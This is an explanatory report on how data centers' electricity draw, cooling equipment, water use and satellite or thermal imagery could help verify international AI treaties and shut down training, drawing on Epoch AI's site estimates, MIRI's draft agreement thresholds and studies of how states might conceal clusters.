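# Power, Cooling and Water Use of Data Centers as Means of Verifying and Halting AI

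## What an AI data center draws, and why that matters for treaties and shutdowns

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses specialized computer chips and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies need these sites both to create AI systems and to run them for customers. The largest now draw as much power as a city. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, for example, needs enough electricity for the population of Seattle, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by the research organization Epoch AI. The record power draw for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state.

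Several research groups have worked out what an international agreement to limit AI development might look like, and all of them face the problem of how one state could check that another is complying. A finished AI model is a file that anyone can copy onto a disk, so it is easier to hide than a data center's substations, power lines, cooling units and water intakes, which are large, slow to build and partly visible from outside. This equipment might expose a data center that a government had not declared, or show how heavily a known one is being used. It might also provide a way to shut a data center down, since chips cannot run without electricity.

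### From the grid to the cooling plant

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compares the power draw of a 100-megawatt site to that of 75,000 homes. Electricity reaches a large site over high-voltage transmission lines and enters through a substation. Transformers there lower the voltage, and switchgear, a bank of heavy switches and breakers, lets the operator isolate one part of the system from the rest. Interconnection means both the physical link to the grid and the legal agreement that permits it. Some operators also generate power on their own side of the utility's meter (behind-the-meter generation), often so that they can open before the grid connection is ready. Epoch AI expects nearly all of these sites to connect to the grid eventually.

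The current then reaches the backup system. If the supply fails, batteries take over almost instantly, and then diesel generators, usually in a long row beside the building, start up. Cutting the grid connection does not by itself switch the chips off. From the backup system, the current runs to the racks, the metal cabinets that hold the servers. Power supplies inside each server convert it to the low-voltage direct current that chips need.

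A chip computes by switching billions of transistors on and off. Each switch moves a little electric charge through material that resists it, which turns the energy into heat. The result of the computation stores none of that energy, and the light pulses that carry answers out of the building account for a trivial share. Fans and pumps move air and water, but friction turns that motion into heat too. A site that takes in 100 megawatts therefore gives off very nearly 100 megawatts of heat, which the operator has to remove before the chips overheat.

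Older designs blow cold air through the servers. Many newer ones pump liquid past the chips, and the warmed liquid then passes its heat to water outside the rack. According to Epoch AI, the water releases that heat outdoors. How it does so determines how much water the site consumes. Dry coolers work like a car radiator and use little water. Evaporative coolers remove about 0.7 kilowatt-hours of heat with each liter that evaporates, so a site that shed 100 megawatts by evaporation alone would lose some 3.5 million liters a day. All of these sites give off heat, but water use is a strong sign of computing only at some of them and is close to useless at others.

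Epoch AI divides a site's power use into nested layers: the AI chips, the servers around them, all the computing equipment including network switches, and the whole facility. IT power is what the computing equipment draws. Facility power adds cooling, losses in power conversion, lighting and other overhead, and is what the utility meters. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. At a PUE of 1.3, a site uses 3 kilowatts of overhead for every 10 kilowatts of computing.

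Power is the rate at which energy is used, so a heater that draws one kilowatt for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour of energy. A customer's load factor is its average draw divided by its peak draw. Households have a low load factor because people cook in the evening and sleep at night. A cluster of chips on a long job runs around the clock, so its load factor is close to 1, which is unusual for a small customer even where its load is an ordinary size.

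Computing has a similar pair of units. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of the kind used in AI. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, which corresponds to power, and the size of a job is measured in total FLOP, which corresponds to energy. Training is the computation that creates or changes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a user's question. Most treaty proposals restrict training above some number of FLOP and allow at least some inference, although the same chips can usually do both.

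### The scale in kilowatts

Researchers usually measure AI hardware in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single NVIDIA H100 AI chip. NVIDIA's *HGX H100 PCF Summary* gives 5,600 watts as the typical consumption of a board with eight H100s, or 700 watts per chip. A complete eight-chip server also contains processors, network cards, memory and fans. It draws up to 10.2 kilowatts according to NVIDIA, or 1,275 watts per chip, so an estimate that counts only the H100s misses almost half of the server's maximum draw.

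Two such servers, with 16 chips, draw up to 20.4 kilowatts. In a modest installation, cooling and conversion losses add a little over a quarter, so the utility's meter shows about 26 kilowatts. An average US household uses a little over one kilowatt, averaged over the year, so the two servers draw about as much power as 20 homes. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, finds the same ratio for a cluster of this size.

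A single site with 100,000 H100s has 12,500 servers and draws about 130 megawatts before cooling, as much as around 100,000 homes. These figures assume the H100s run at full power. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the same number of H100-equivalents in recent hardware draws less.

### Finding, checking and stopping

Proposals to monitor data centers' electricity and heat have different purposes, and a measurement that suits one purpose can be worthless for another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful way to sort these purposes. In its scheme, operators of large AI clusters declare what they own and what they use it for, and the verifier then checks that the declarations are complete, meaning that they list every relevant site, and correct, meaning that the declared sites do what their operators say. Baker and colleagues add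 that a verification regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a state that wants to cheat will choose the route on which it is least likely to get caught. For example, even perfect meters in every declared building would not reveal an undeclared one.

Testing for completeness means searching for hidden sites without knowing where to look or counting on help from whoever is hiding them. The signal therefore has to be observable from outside, across a whole country, at an acceptable cost. It also has to distinguish AI sites from smelters, factories and ordinary data centers. The false-alarm rate, the share of compliant cases that a test wrongly flags, matters a great deal. Suppose that a country has 10,000 large electricity users and that five of them conceal AI clusters. A test that catches all five but wrongly flags one percent of the others sends inspectors to about 105 addresses,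 and about 100 of them have no hidden cluster. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that confirming that something is not happening anywhere often takes an exhaustive search. The signal can be crude, though, because it only has to identify buildings worth visiting.

To verify correctness, inspectors visit a known site with the operator's consent. They can install their own meters, even one per rack, so the power draw doesn't need to be visible from afar. The verifier then needs either training and inference to leave different patterns in the power draw, or the energy used to match the declared work closely enough to leave no room for a secret job. Either way, the equipment must resist tampering, because the party under suspicion owns the building.

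Stopping computation requires control more than information. Someone must have the authority and the physical means to cut the power, the cut must take effect before the harm is done, and backup power must not keep the servers running. Verifying a shutdown is comparatively simple, because a site with no power flowing to its servers is not computing. Knowing when to act is harder. Harack and colleagues rate an agreement on detecting and responding to computational emergencies as not verifiable today, and answer "maybe" to whether five years of serious effort would change that. They judge that rules on computing inside data centers would be verifiable after the same five years.

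### What researchers proposed in 2024 and 2025

Proposals to monitor electricity and heat appeared early in the literature on AI treaties. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) listed ten methods for detecting unauthorized data centers and training runs, including remote sensing and energy monitoring. They classified both as national technical means, the arms-control term for ways of checking another state without its cooperation. They considered infrared imaging particularly promising because the heat of so many chips is hard to mask. As a precedent for energy monitoring, they pointed to economics researchers who had compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption to argue that the official figures were too high. A verifier might similarly use the energy supplied to a data center to estimate the FLOP performed there. They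 cautioned that coarse readings might catch only large violations and that converting energy into FLOP needed more research.

Three months later, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argued in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that verifiers should concentrate on tracking chips, with data centers as a secondary target. Their argument starts with distributed training, in which several networked sites train one model. A run that needs 100,000 H100s might then use 20 sites with 5,000 each, and they reason that a state bent on cheating could afford this even if it raised the cost by 30 percent. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 US homes. They think that is probably too little to make a site stand out, since about 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity.

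Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80 percent of data center power went to work other than AI, so a search for data centers would also turn up mostly the wrong ones. That estimate dates from 2024, and the building boom since then has probably lowered the share. Their point about efficiency, however, has grown stronger with time. They estimate that computing per watt improves about 1.6 times a year, so the same amount of computing needs about a tenth of the power after five years. Chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 factories. Scher and Thiergart still wanted verifiers to watch data center construction as well, and they thought that focusing on data centers might suffice where the adversary is a company under domestic law.

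The proposals make only cautious claims about whether inspectors could tell what kind of work a known site is doing from its power draw. Scher and Thiergart say this would be difficult if a state were trying to deceive inspectors, but might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then record the power pattern of each kind of job. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their report says more confidently that verifiers could use sample workloads from a data center to learn which patterns of power draw and network traffic are innocuous, which would make monitoring from outside much more effective. Harack and colleagues hold that even detailed power data from inside a data center cannot yet reliably reveal the kind of work under way, whether or not the operator tries to disguise it.

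Baker and colleagues class satellite images, infrared images and the sorting of workloads by power draw as supplementary methods, which they consider either too limited in scope or clearly possible to circumvent. Power meters inside the data center, however, belong to one of their six main layers of verification. In this layer, the operator declares its jobs, and the verifier re-runs a sample of them on trusted machines to check the declarations. The verifier also uses the meters to estimate independently how much computing took place in total. If the declared jobs do not add up to that total, some computing was not declared. Tight margins of error might require a sensor for nearly every chip, which would mean millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less exact. Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems in this layer, including how to predict the power draw of a given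 job on given hardware.

Harack and colleagues make the most careful case for using grid data to find data centers. They assume, pessimistically, that training can be spread across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, but they still expect information about a country's power infrastructure to help reveal data centers it hasn't declared. They worry that a state may refuse to share a map of its grid because the map would be valuable to an enemy. Cryptographic methods could in principle compare one side's declarations with the other side's intelligence without showing either in full, but a cleverly designed query might still reveal more than it should.

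These reports are not fully independent. Aaron Scher is also an author of the Harack report, and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and Baker's, so where the reports agree, they partly repeat a shared view. None of them tested power monitoring on a real grid.

### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

The most concrete numbers come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build AI far beyond human ability. In November 2025 its governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full treaty text with commentary. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the advance of AI capabilities. MIRI has continued to publicize the proposal, most recently with a *Summary*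 (2026) for a wider audience.

The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any further training above 10^23 FLOP for models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. Runs above 10^22 FLOP that aren't banned would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Scher and colleagues set the ban slightly below the computation used to train leading models as of August 2025. They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They describe all these numbers as best guesses that may be revised.

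A second set of limits applies to hardware. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or more accelerator memory (1,280 gigabytes), would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a job over a network. The memory limit is meant to hinder illicit training across many small clusters. Two of NVIDIA's eight-chip servers, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would fall just within the limits. States would have 120 days to find and register every larger group.

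The hardware limit follows from the training limits. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips that achieve half their theoretical speed, which brings the rate back to 989 trillion. Sixteen chips then perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. An owner who stays within the hardware limit can therefore reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but needs two years to reach the banned range, which starts at 10^24.

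The table lists the times for larger clusters, the power their servers draw (at 1,275 watts per chip), and how Scher and colleagues rate electrical monitoring as a way for states to check on each other.

| H100-equivalents | Power of the servers | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Electrical monitoring between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 128 MW | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours | very useful |
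| 10,000 | 13 MW | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | very useful |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | about 3 hours | 12 days | no rating |
| 100 | 128 kW | 1.2 days | 117 days | no rating |
| 16 | 20 kW | 7.3 days | 2 years | no rating |

The ratings are even lower for a government's search within its own borders, with "somewhat useful" at the two largest sizes and no rating below those. A government at home can also order owners to report their chips, obtain sales records and send the police, and the draft relies on those powers for small clusters. According to the commentary, clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and those of 10,000 probably are too, but it is unclear whether those of 1,000 are, and those below 100 would be hard to find. The legal limit of 16 chips is therefore far below any cluster size that its drafters expect power monitoring to find.

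Under the same assumptions, a banned run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 hours of H100 time. At 1,275 watts per chip, that uses about 360 megawatt-hours, as much as 34 US homes use in a year. A site with 100,000 chips would use that much in under three hours. The run would be too small to notice in the site's monthly electricity bill, so a verifier there would need much more than the monthly total.

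Scher and colleagues are also less worried than Harack and colleagues about access to electricity data, which they consider less sensitive than most intelligence and therefore easier to share. They picture inspectors visiting every aluminum smelter, if necessary, to check that nobody has converted one into a data center.

### Hopeful and skeptical readings

The optimistic case for monitoring power use is that large-scale computing needs a large, steady supply of electricity and turns all of it into heat, whatever the operator declares. Satellites can pick out the biggest sites, and grid records might reveal smaller ones. Parshall goes furthest, arguing that even a 16-chip cluster draws too much power for a residential meter and stands out among commercial ones unless it is masked by a larger customer's load. In many of his scenarios, the physical inspections needed to cover the remaining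 cases would be of the same order as the roughly 30,000 that the US workplace safety regulator carries out each year.

Skeptics reply that a treaty has to work against a state that knows its rules and plans around them. Such a state could spread its training over "islands", small clusters at many separate sites. Thousands of ordinary businesses each draw as much power as one of these sites would, and each new generation of chips would reduce the power needed further. At sites the verifier does know about, a meter measures how much power is used but gives very little information about what it is used for. Skeptics therefore think that power data can support other evidence, but that verifiers should focus mainly on the chips themselves, from the factory onward.

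## What satellites and thermal cameras can see

Satellites let a state look for undeclared data centers in another country without that country's permission. Most of the public evidence on how well this works comes from Epoch AI, which keeps a database of large AI data centers and estimates each one's power, largely from the cooling equipment outside it. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher there, said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that direct information on a site's power is often scarce but cooling is a good clue to it, and that power can then be used to estimate computing capacity and cost.

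### From fans to megawatts

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the search for a site usually starts with a news report, a company announcement or a tip on social media. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers looked for freshly cleared land there and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data center in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers also came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

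Cooling units, backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. From above, the cooling units look like boxes with fans on top, on the roof or beside the walls. Backup generators are plainer boxes in a neat row. A substation in the United States is usually an open gray lot full of metal frames and cables, but in China it is often inside a building. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst for the Federation of American Scientists, adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. The analyst could identify these features in images where each pixel covers 50 centimeters or less, but counting the small fans on a chiller takes pixels of about 30 centimeters.

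The fans matter because the size of a cooling unit limits how much heat it can remove. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. Two formulas then give the power of the site:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

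Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for the heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling plant also has to remove. Peak PUE is the PUE at full capacity. It is slightly higher than the annual average because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence.

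One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow in a permit document implies nearly the same figure. But cooling capacity can be a poor guide to computing. The cooling overhead is between 1 and the peak PUE, so 210.5 megawatts of cooling should correspond to between 175 and 210 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 megawatts per building. Spare cooling capacity or towers that serve more than one building might explain the gap.

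Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. When it compared the model's results with other figures, such as estimates based on the number of chips, the results were between 77 and 118 percent of those figures. However, it had tuned the model on the same reference data, so errors may be larger at new sites. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that a figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that range is about 71 to 140 megawatts.

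Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another causes much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and their model estimated a single building's power use at 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the mistake because that figure was implausibly high for a building of that size.

### Stargate Abilene, building by building

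Stargate Abilene, in Texas, has eight buildings surrounded by rows of boxes. Each box has 24 fans, which identifies it as an air-cooled chiller. Epoch AI estimated the facility power of each building from six sources, including company reports, the cooling model and a calculation from the number of chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the IT power of each building at 103 megawatts, which implies a peak PUE of about 1.43. With roughly 50,000 chips per building, the IT power is about 2 kilowatts per chip, including the chip's share of the servers and network.

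The dated images show how analysts decide when a building has started operating. Land clearing for the first two buildings began in May 2024, and Building 1 had its chillers by late June 2025. In an image from September 26, cars were neatly parked beside Building 1, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2, so Epoch AI counted only Building 1 as operational. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on March 24, 2026, but few cars stood beside them. A month later Oracle, which owns the chips, said that 200 megawatts were running, which matched the capacity of the first two buildings alone. Epoch AI therefore dated the start of Buildings 3 and 4 to late May, two months after they first looked complete.

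In September 2026, Oracle announced that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, or exactly 103 megawatts per building. This match is reassuring, but it is not a blind test of the satellite method, because the 103-megawatt figure first came from Crusoe, the site's developer. The current total of 824 megawatts includes two buildings that no image had shown to be working. Epoch AI estimated that Building 8 would start working in early November, assuming it would take as long as Building 3 had from a similar stage of construction.

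Where companies disclose less, analysts depend more on small visual clues. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates when several buildings began operating at a Huawei data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, partly from colored smears on the cooling fans, parked cars, and condensed vapor above the cooling towers. The smears appear because satellite cameras commonly record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning blade is in a slightly different place in each color. But turning fans don't prove that the chips are working. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* notes the same smears on a few fans at a Meta site in Alabama while still estimating the site's IT power at zero.

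Satellite images are most useful during construction, and they can expose false claims. The Federation of American Scientists report follows a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that work had begun. A free satellite image with 10-meter pixels confirmed this. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. After a data center opens, its exterior changes little, and parked vehicles are a sign of staff rather than of computing, according to the report.

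### How much of the world Epoch AI has covered

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the database with 13 sites, all in the United States, that held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it had 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of that capacity. A later count was 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, and the newest is 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power.

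Epoch AI estimated that the sites it tracks held 46 percent of deployed AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. The number of sites has grown more than sevenfold in 13 months, but their share of capacity has roughly tripled. The share grew more slowly partly because the world's stock of chips also grew, and partly because the first 13 sites were among the largest, so each later one adds less.

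The 46 percent is not the chance that a satellite search would find a given site. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest data centers, leaves out most that opened before 2024 and has not tried to find every site. A government with its own satellites and intelligence services could find more. But most owners of the sites in the database had announced them, applied for permits or attracted reporters, and none is known to have disguised a site to deceive a treaty inspector. The database is therefore good evidence that outsiders can measure a large site once they know where it is, but much weaker evidence that they could find one whose owner wanted to hide it.

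Epoch AI says it misses obscure sites, and that many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of AI computing. Its model also does not cover some larger ones. Amazon's standard data center, for example, can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building.

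Searching a whole country for unknown data centers would be difficult. According to the Federation of American Scientists report, analysts probably could not reliably find even data centers of 50 to 100 megawatts or more without knowing their locations, because the buildings may look too generic. The report lists commercial images starting at about $15 per square kilometer. At that price, a single pass over the roughly 9 million square kilometers of land in the United States would cost at least $135 million, not including analysis. Governments with their own satellites would not pay that price, but they would still need people or software to sort through the images. Clouds and smoke would leave gaps that only repeat passes could fill.

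### Heat as seen from orbit

An ordinary photograph shows that a chiller exists. A thermal camera can help show whether it is running by recording infrared radiation, which increases with surface temperature. SatVu, a British company that sells thermal images to investors and governments, has promoted its satellites for this use. In December 2025, it released an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with pixels 3.5 meters across (SatVu, 2025). The image shows heat at rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and SatVu says it makes clear which parts of the site are active and which are dormant.

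That is a plausible reading, but the company gives no estimate in megawatts and no comparison with the mine's own records. The picture was also old. Pultarova (2025), in *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, reports that SatVu most likely took it in 2023 and that the site is probably the Riot Platforms mine, which uses 700 megawatts. A mine of that size is easy to detect, and the heat pattern does not show whether the computers are mining bitcoin or running AI.

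Nearly all of a data center's power ends up as heat, but most of that heat leaves in moving air or water vapor, and a thermal camera records only what surfaces radiate. This makes it hard to read the power draw from a thermal image. A surface at 35°C radiates about 60 watts per square meter more than one at 25°C, so ten thousand square meters of it would radiate an extra 0.6 megawatts, a tiny part of the heat from a 100-megawatt site. Fans carry away most of the rest, and the temperature depends on how much air they move. Ten metric tons of air per second, warmed by 10°C, remove about 100 megawatts, while five tons per second, warmed by the same amount, remove only 50. Sites with these two airflows could look equally hot, and the Federation of American Scientists report points out that images do not reveal how fast the fans turn.

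Roof insulation keeps the servers' heat from reaching the surface, and bare metal looks colder to an infrared camera than it is. Evaporative cooling towers release much of their heat as vapor without getting very hot. During the day, the sun warms every roof in the area. Night images avoid that problem, and Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* reports that SatVu's newest satellite, HotSat-2, has taken such images of a gas plant in Australia.

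HotSat-2 records a single band, the mid-wave infrared. In a study of underwater data centers, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser explain that measuring the sea's absolute temperature requires two bands at longer wavelengths, because the difference between them shows how much radiation water vapor has absorbed. Water vapor also absorbs radiation above a data center, so HotSat-2 is probably better at showing that one transformer is warmer than its neighbor than at measuring the exact temperature of either.

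In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), SatVu promises to detect the moment a data center starts work and offers oversight around the clock, "regardless of weather". Clouds block infrared radiation, so the weather claim can't be literally true. SatVu also had no working satellite when it made the promise in January 2026. Its first had operated only from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*, and HotSat-2 launched on March 30, 2026. The first images, which SatVu presented in May in *First light, real insight* (2026), show three energy sites and no data center.

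A satellite in low orbit passes over any one place for only minutes at a time. Each SatVu image covers 16 square kilometers, so it would take more than 550,000 images to cover the land area of the United States once. A training run banned by MIRI's draft agreement could also happen between passes, since it would take 100,000 H100s only about three hours. Thermal images are therefore better suited to checking a known site over weeks or months. For example, if a state said it had shut down a data center, repeated night images of warm transformers would be a good reason to send inspectors.

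### The line at 10 megawatts

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to estimate how small a data center can be before satellites miss it. Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival. They divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three problems: preventing misuse of supervised chips, bringing new chips under supervision, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. For each problem, they ask how far the permitted amount of computing could fall before enforcement broke down. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because a small data center looks like other small buildings, whereas supervisors can monitor known chips one by one however few there are.

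Their argument rests mostly on cooling equipment. The table gives their three sizes, with shares from a US government survey of commercial buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | cooling towers: 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m², 43% of larger ones |
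| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | central chillers: 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 | 100 kW | packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters, and a bank of tall cooling towers is unusual beside such a small building. Some sites, like Abilene, have no cooling towers, but a 10-megawatt site of that kind would still have an unusual amount of equipment for its size, because it needs about ten air-cooled chillers that each remove around a megawatt of heat. A 1-megawatt site needs only one or two, as many as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have. A 100-kilowatt cluster fits into a 12-meter shipping container and needs only equipment that an ordinary shop would have. Of the nearly 6 million commercial buildings in the United States, roughly 180,000 have central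 chillers and about 2.5 million have packaged units, based on the percentages in the table.

Even when looking only for sites above 10 megawatts, a searcher would have to sort through legitimate ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers of that size worldwide. The estimate probably leaves out many in China and many that companies run for themselves. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts. These numbers are small enough for inspectors to visit every site. Above 100 kilowatts, the estimate rises to 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, not counting other buildings with similar equipment.

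The direct evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin. It comes from an automated classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer tested in 2025. The classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed every smaller one, but the sample included only four smaller ones, with capacities from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The detection rate for real data centers also doesn't measure how often the classifier mistakes other sites for data centers.

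The threshold is in megawatts, so a site can fit more computing under it as chips improve. At Abilene, each megawatt of IT power supports about 1,240 H100-equivalents. A site with the same hardware could run the equivalent of 12,000 H100s on less than 10 megawatts of IT power. Under the assumptions of MIRI's draft, it could complete a banned run in about a day.

Aircraft and drones can photograph a site from the side and with centimeter-sized pixels, which resolves some cases that satellite images leave unclear. According to the Federation of American Scientists report, photographs taken from a plane in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, which had permits for 15. But a state can close its airspace, and it would have the most reason to do so over sites it wanted to hide.

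### Deliberate concealment

The owners of the data centers discussed so far made no effort to hide them. If an owner did try, Koopmanschap and Barten think that sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go unnoticed, though they consider the upper end of that range difficult to conceal. They also count chips to estimate how many could be hidden. Epoch AI's data linked 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000, so the count puts only a very loose limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

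The easiest way to hide a data center is probably to put it in an ordinary industrial building. Large factories already have heavy power connections, and companies openly convert them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* reports that the Stargate project is using a Foxconn plant in Lordstown, Ohio, that already had a substation. Deliveries and staff would also attract less notice at a working factory than on an empty plot. A building's shape does little to identify a data center, since Meta has put part of its Prometheus data center in weatherproof tents. A large converted factory would still give off tens or hundreds of megawatts of heat, so a change in its cooling equipment might reveal the conversion. No public study has measured how often analysts would spot such a change.

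Underground sites would cost more and take longer to build, because the operator would have to excavate or adapt a cavity and bring power in and heat out. Rock hides the servers from every kind of satellite camera, but the heat still has to be released somewhere. Construction is also hard to keep secret, because each additional worker could inform on the project. The Abilene data center took about two years and a few thousand construction workers, according to Epoch AI.

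Underwater data centers have been studied most closely. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea. That would take 150 to 200 megawatts and, at 2 megawatts per capsule, 75 to 100 sealed capsules on the seabed. Existing projects are far smaller. Microsoft ran 864 servers on 240 kilowatts off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020 and later dropped the idea. A partly submerged Chinese site near Shanghai was operating at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

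Submarine cables already carry gigawatts of electricity and seawater removes heat well, so the main obstacle to running a data center under the sea would be repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians often fix such faults by hand, by cleaning a fiber or reseating a connector, which they can't do inside a sealed capsule. The operator would have to install many spare parts in advance and accept long delays.

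Once in operation, such a site would be hard to find. Teague and colleagues calculate that currents would usually dilute the heat enough to keep warming at the sea surface below its natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. In a calm lake, they estimate a rise of 0.7 to 2.4°C. Transformers hum steadily at 100 or 120 hertz, but so do ships, pumping stations and wind farms. Underwater microphones would also have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometers to pick up the hum, which generally means inside the other state's territorial waters.

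Construction would be much more conspicuous. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which is a fair proxy for the ability to make the capsules, and their shipyards are large and well known. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables that such a site needs. These ships can be tracked by their transponders, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has switched its transponder off. Repair visits would give inspectors more chances to catch the operator. A state could still escape detection by finishing the work before a treaty came into force, or by laying the cable during a commercial project. Teague and colleagues conclude that cheating would be much harder at sea than in a mine or a disguised factory. They think that these land sites may be easier to detect once they are running, but harder to catch during construction.

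### Who is using the site, and for what

Finding a data center does not reveal who controls the chips inside. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes a site in Memphis that SpaceXAI owns and uses alongside Anthropic and Cursor. Satellite images cannot show that arrangement, and such rental contracts are often secret. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* names ByteDance only as a possible owner and user of the chips at a large campus in Inner Mongolia. A treaty that limits what each company may train would need records or inspections to establish who controls the chips.

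Aerial and satellite images also don't show which type of chip a site uses. Epoch AI usually infers it from which chips the company was buying at the time, and this inference strongly affects estimates of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates that the site has 169 megawatts of IT power, almost the same as Huawei's site at Horinger, but well under half the computing capacity, because Epoch AI assumes that Alibaba uses Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip.

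| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW | User, according to Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 | OpenAI |
| Google Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 | Google DeepMind (speculative) |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 | possibly ByteDance |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 | none listed |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 MW | 32,000 | 190 | probably Alibaba |

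Abilene has more than six times as much computing capacity per megawatt as Zhangbei. A verifier who measured the power of both sites perfectly but didn't know which chips they contained could still be wrong about their computing capacity by that factor.

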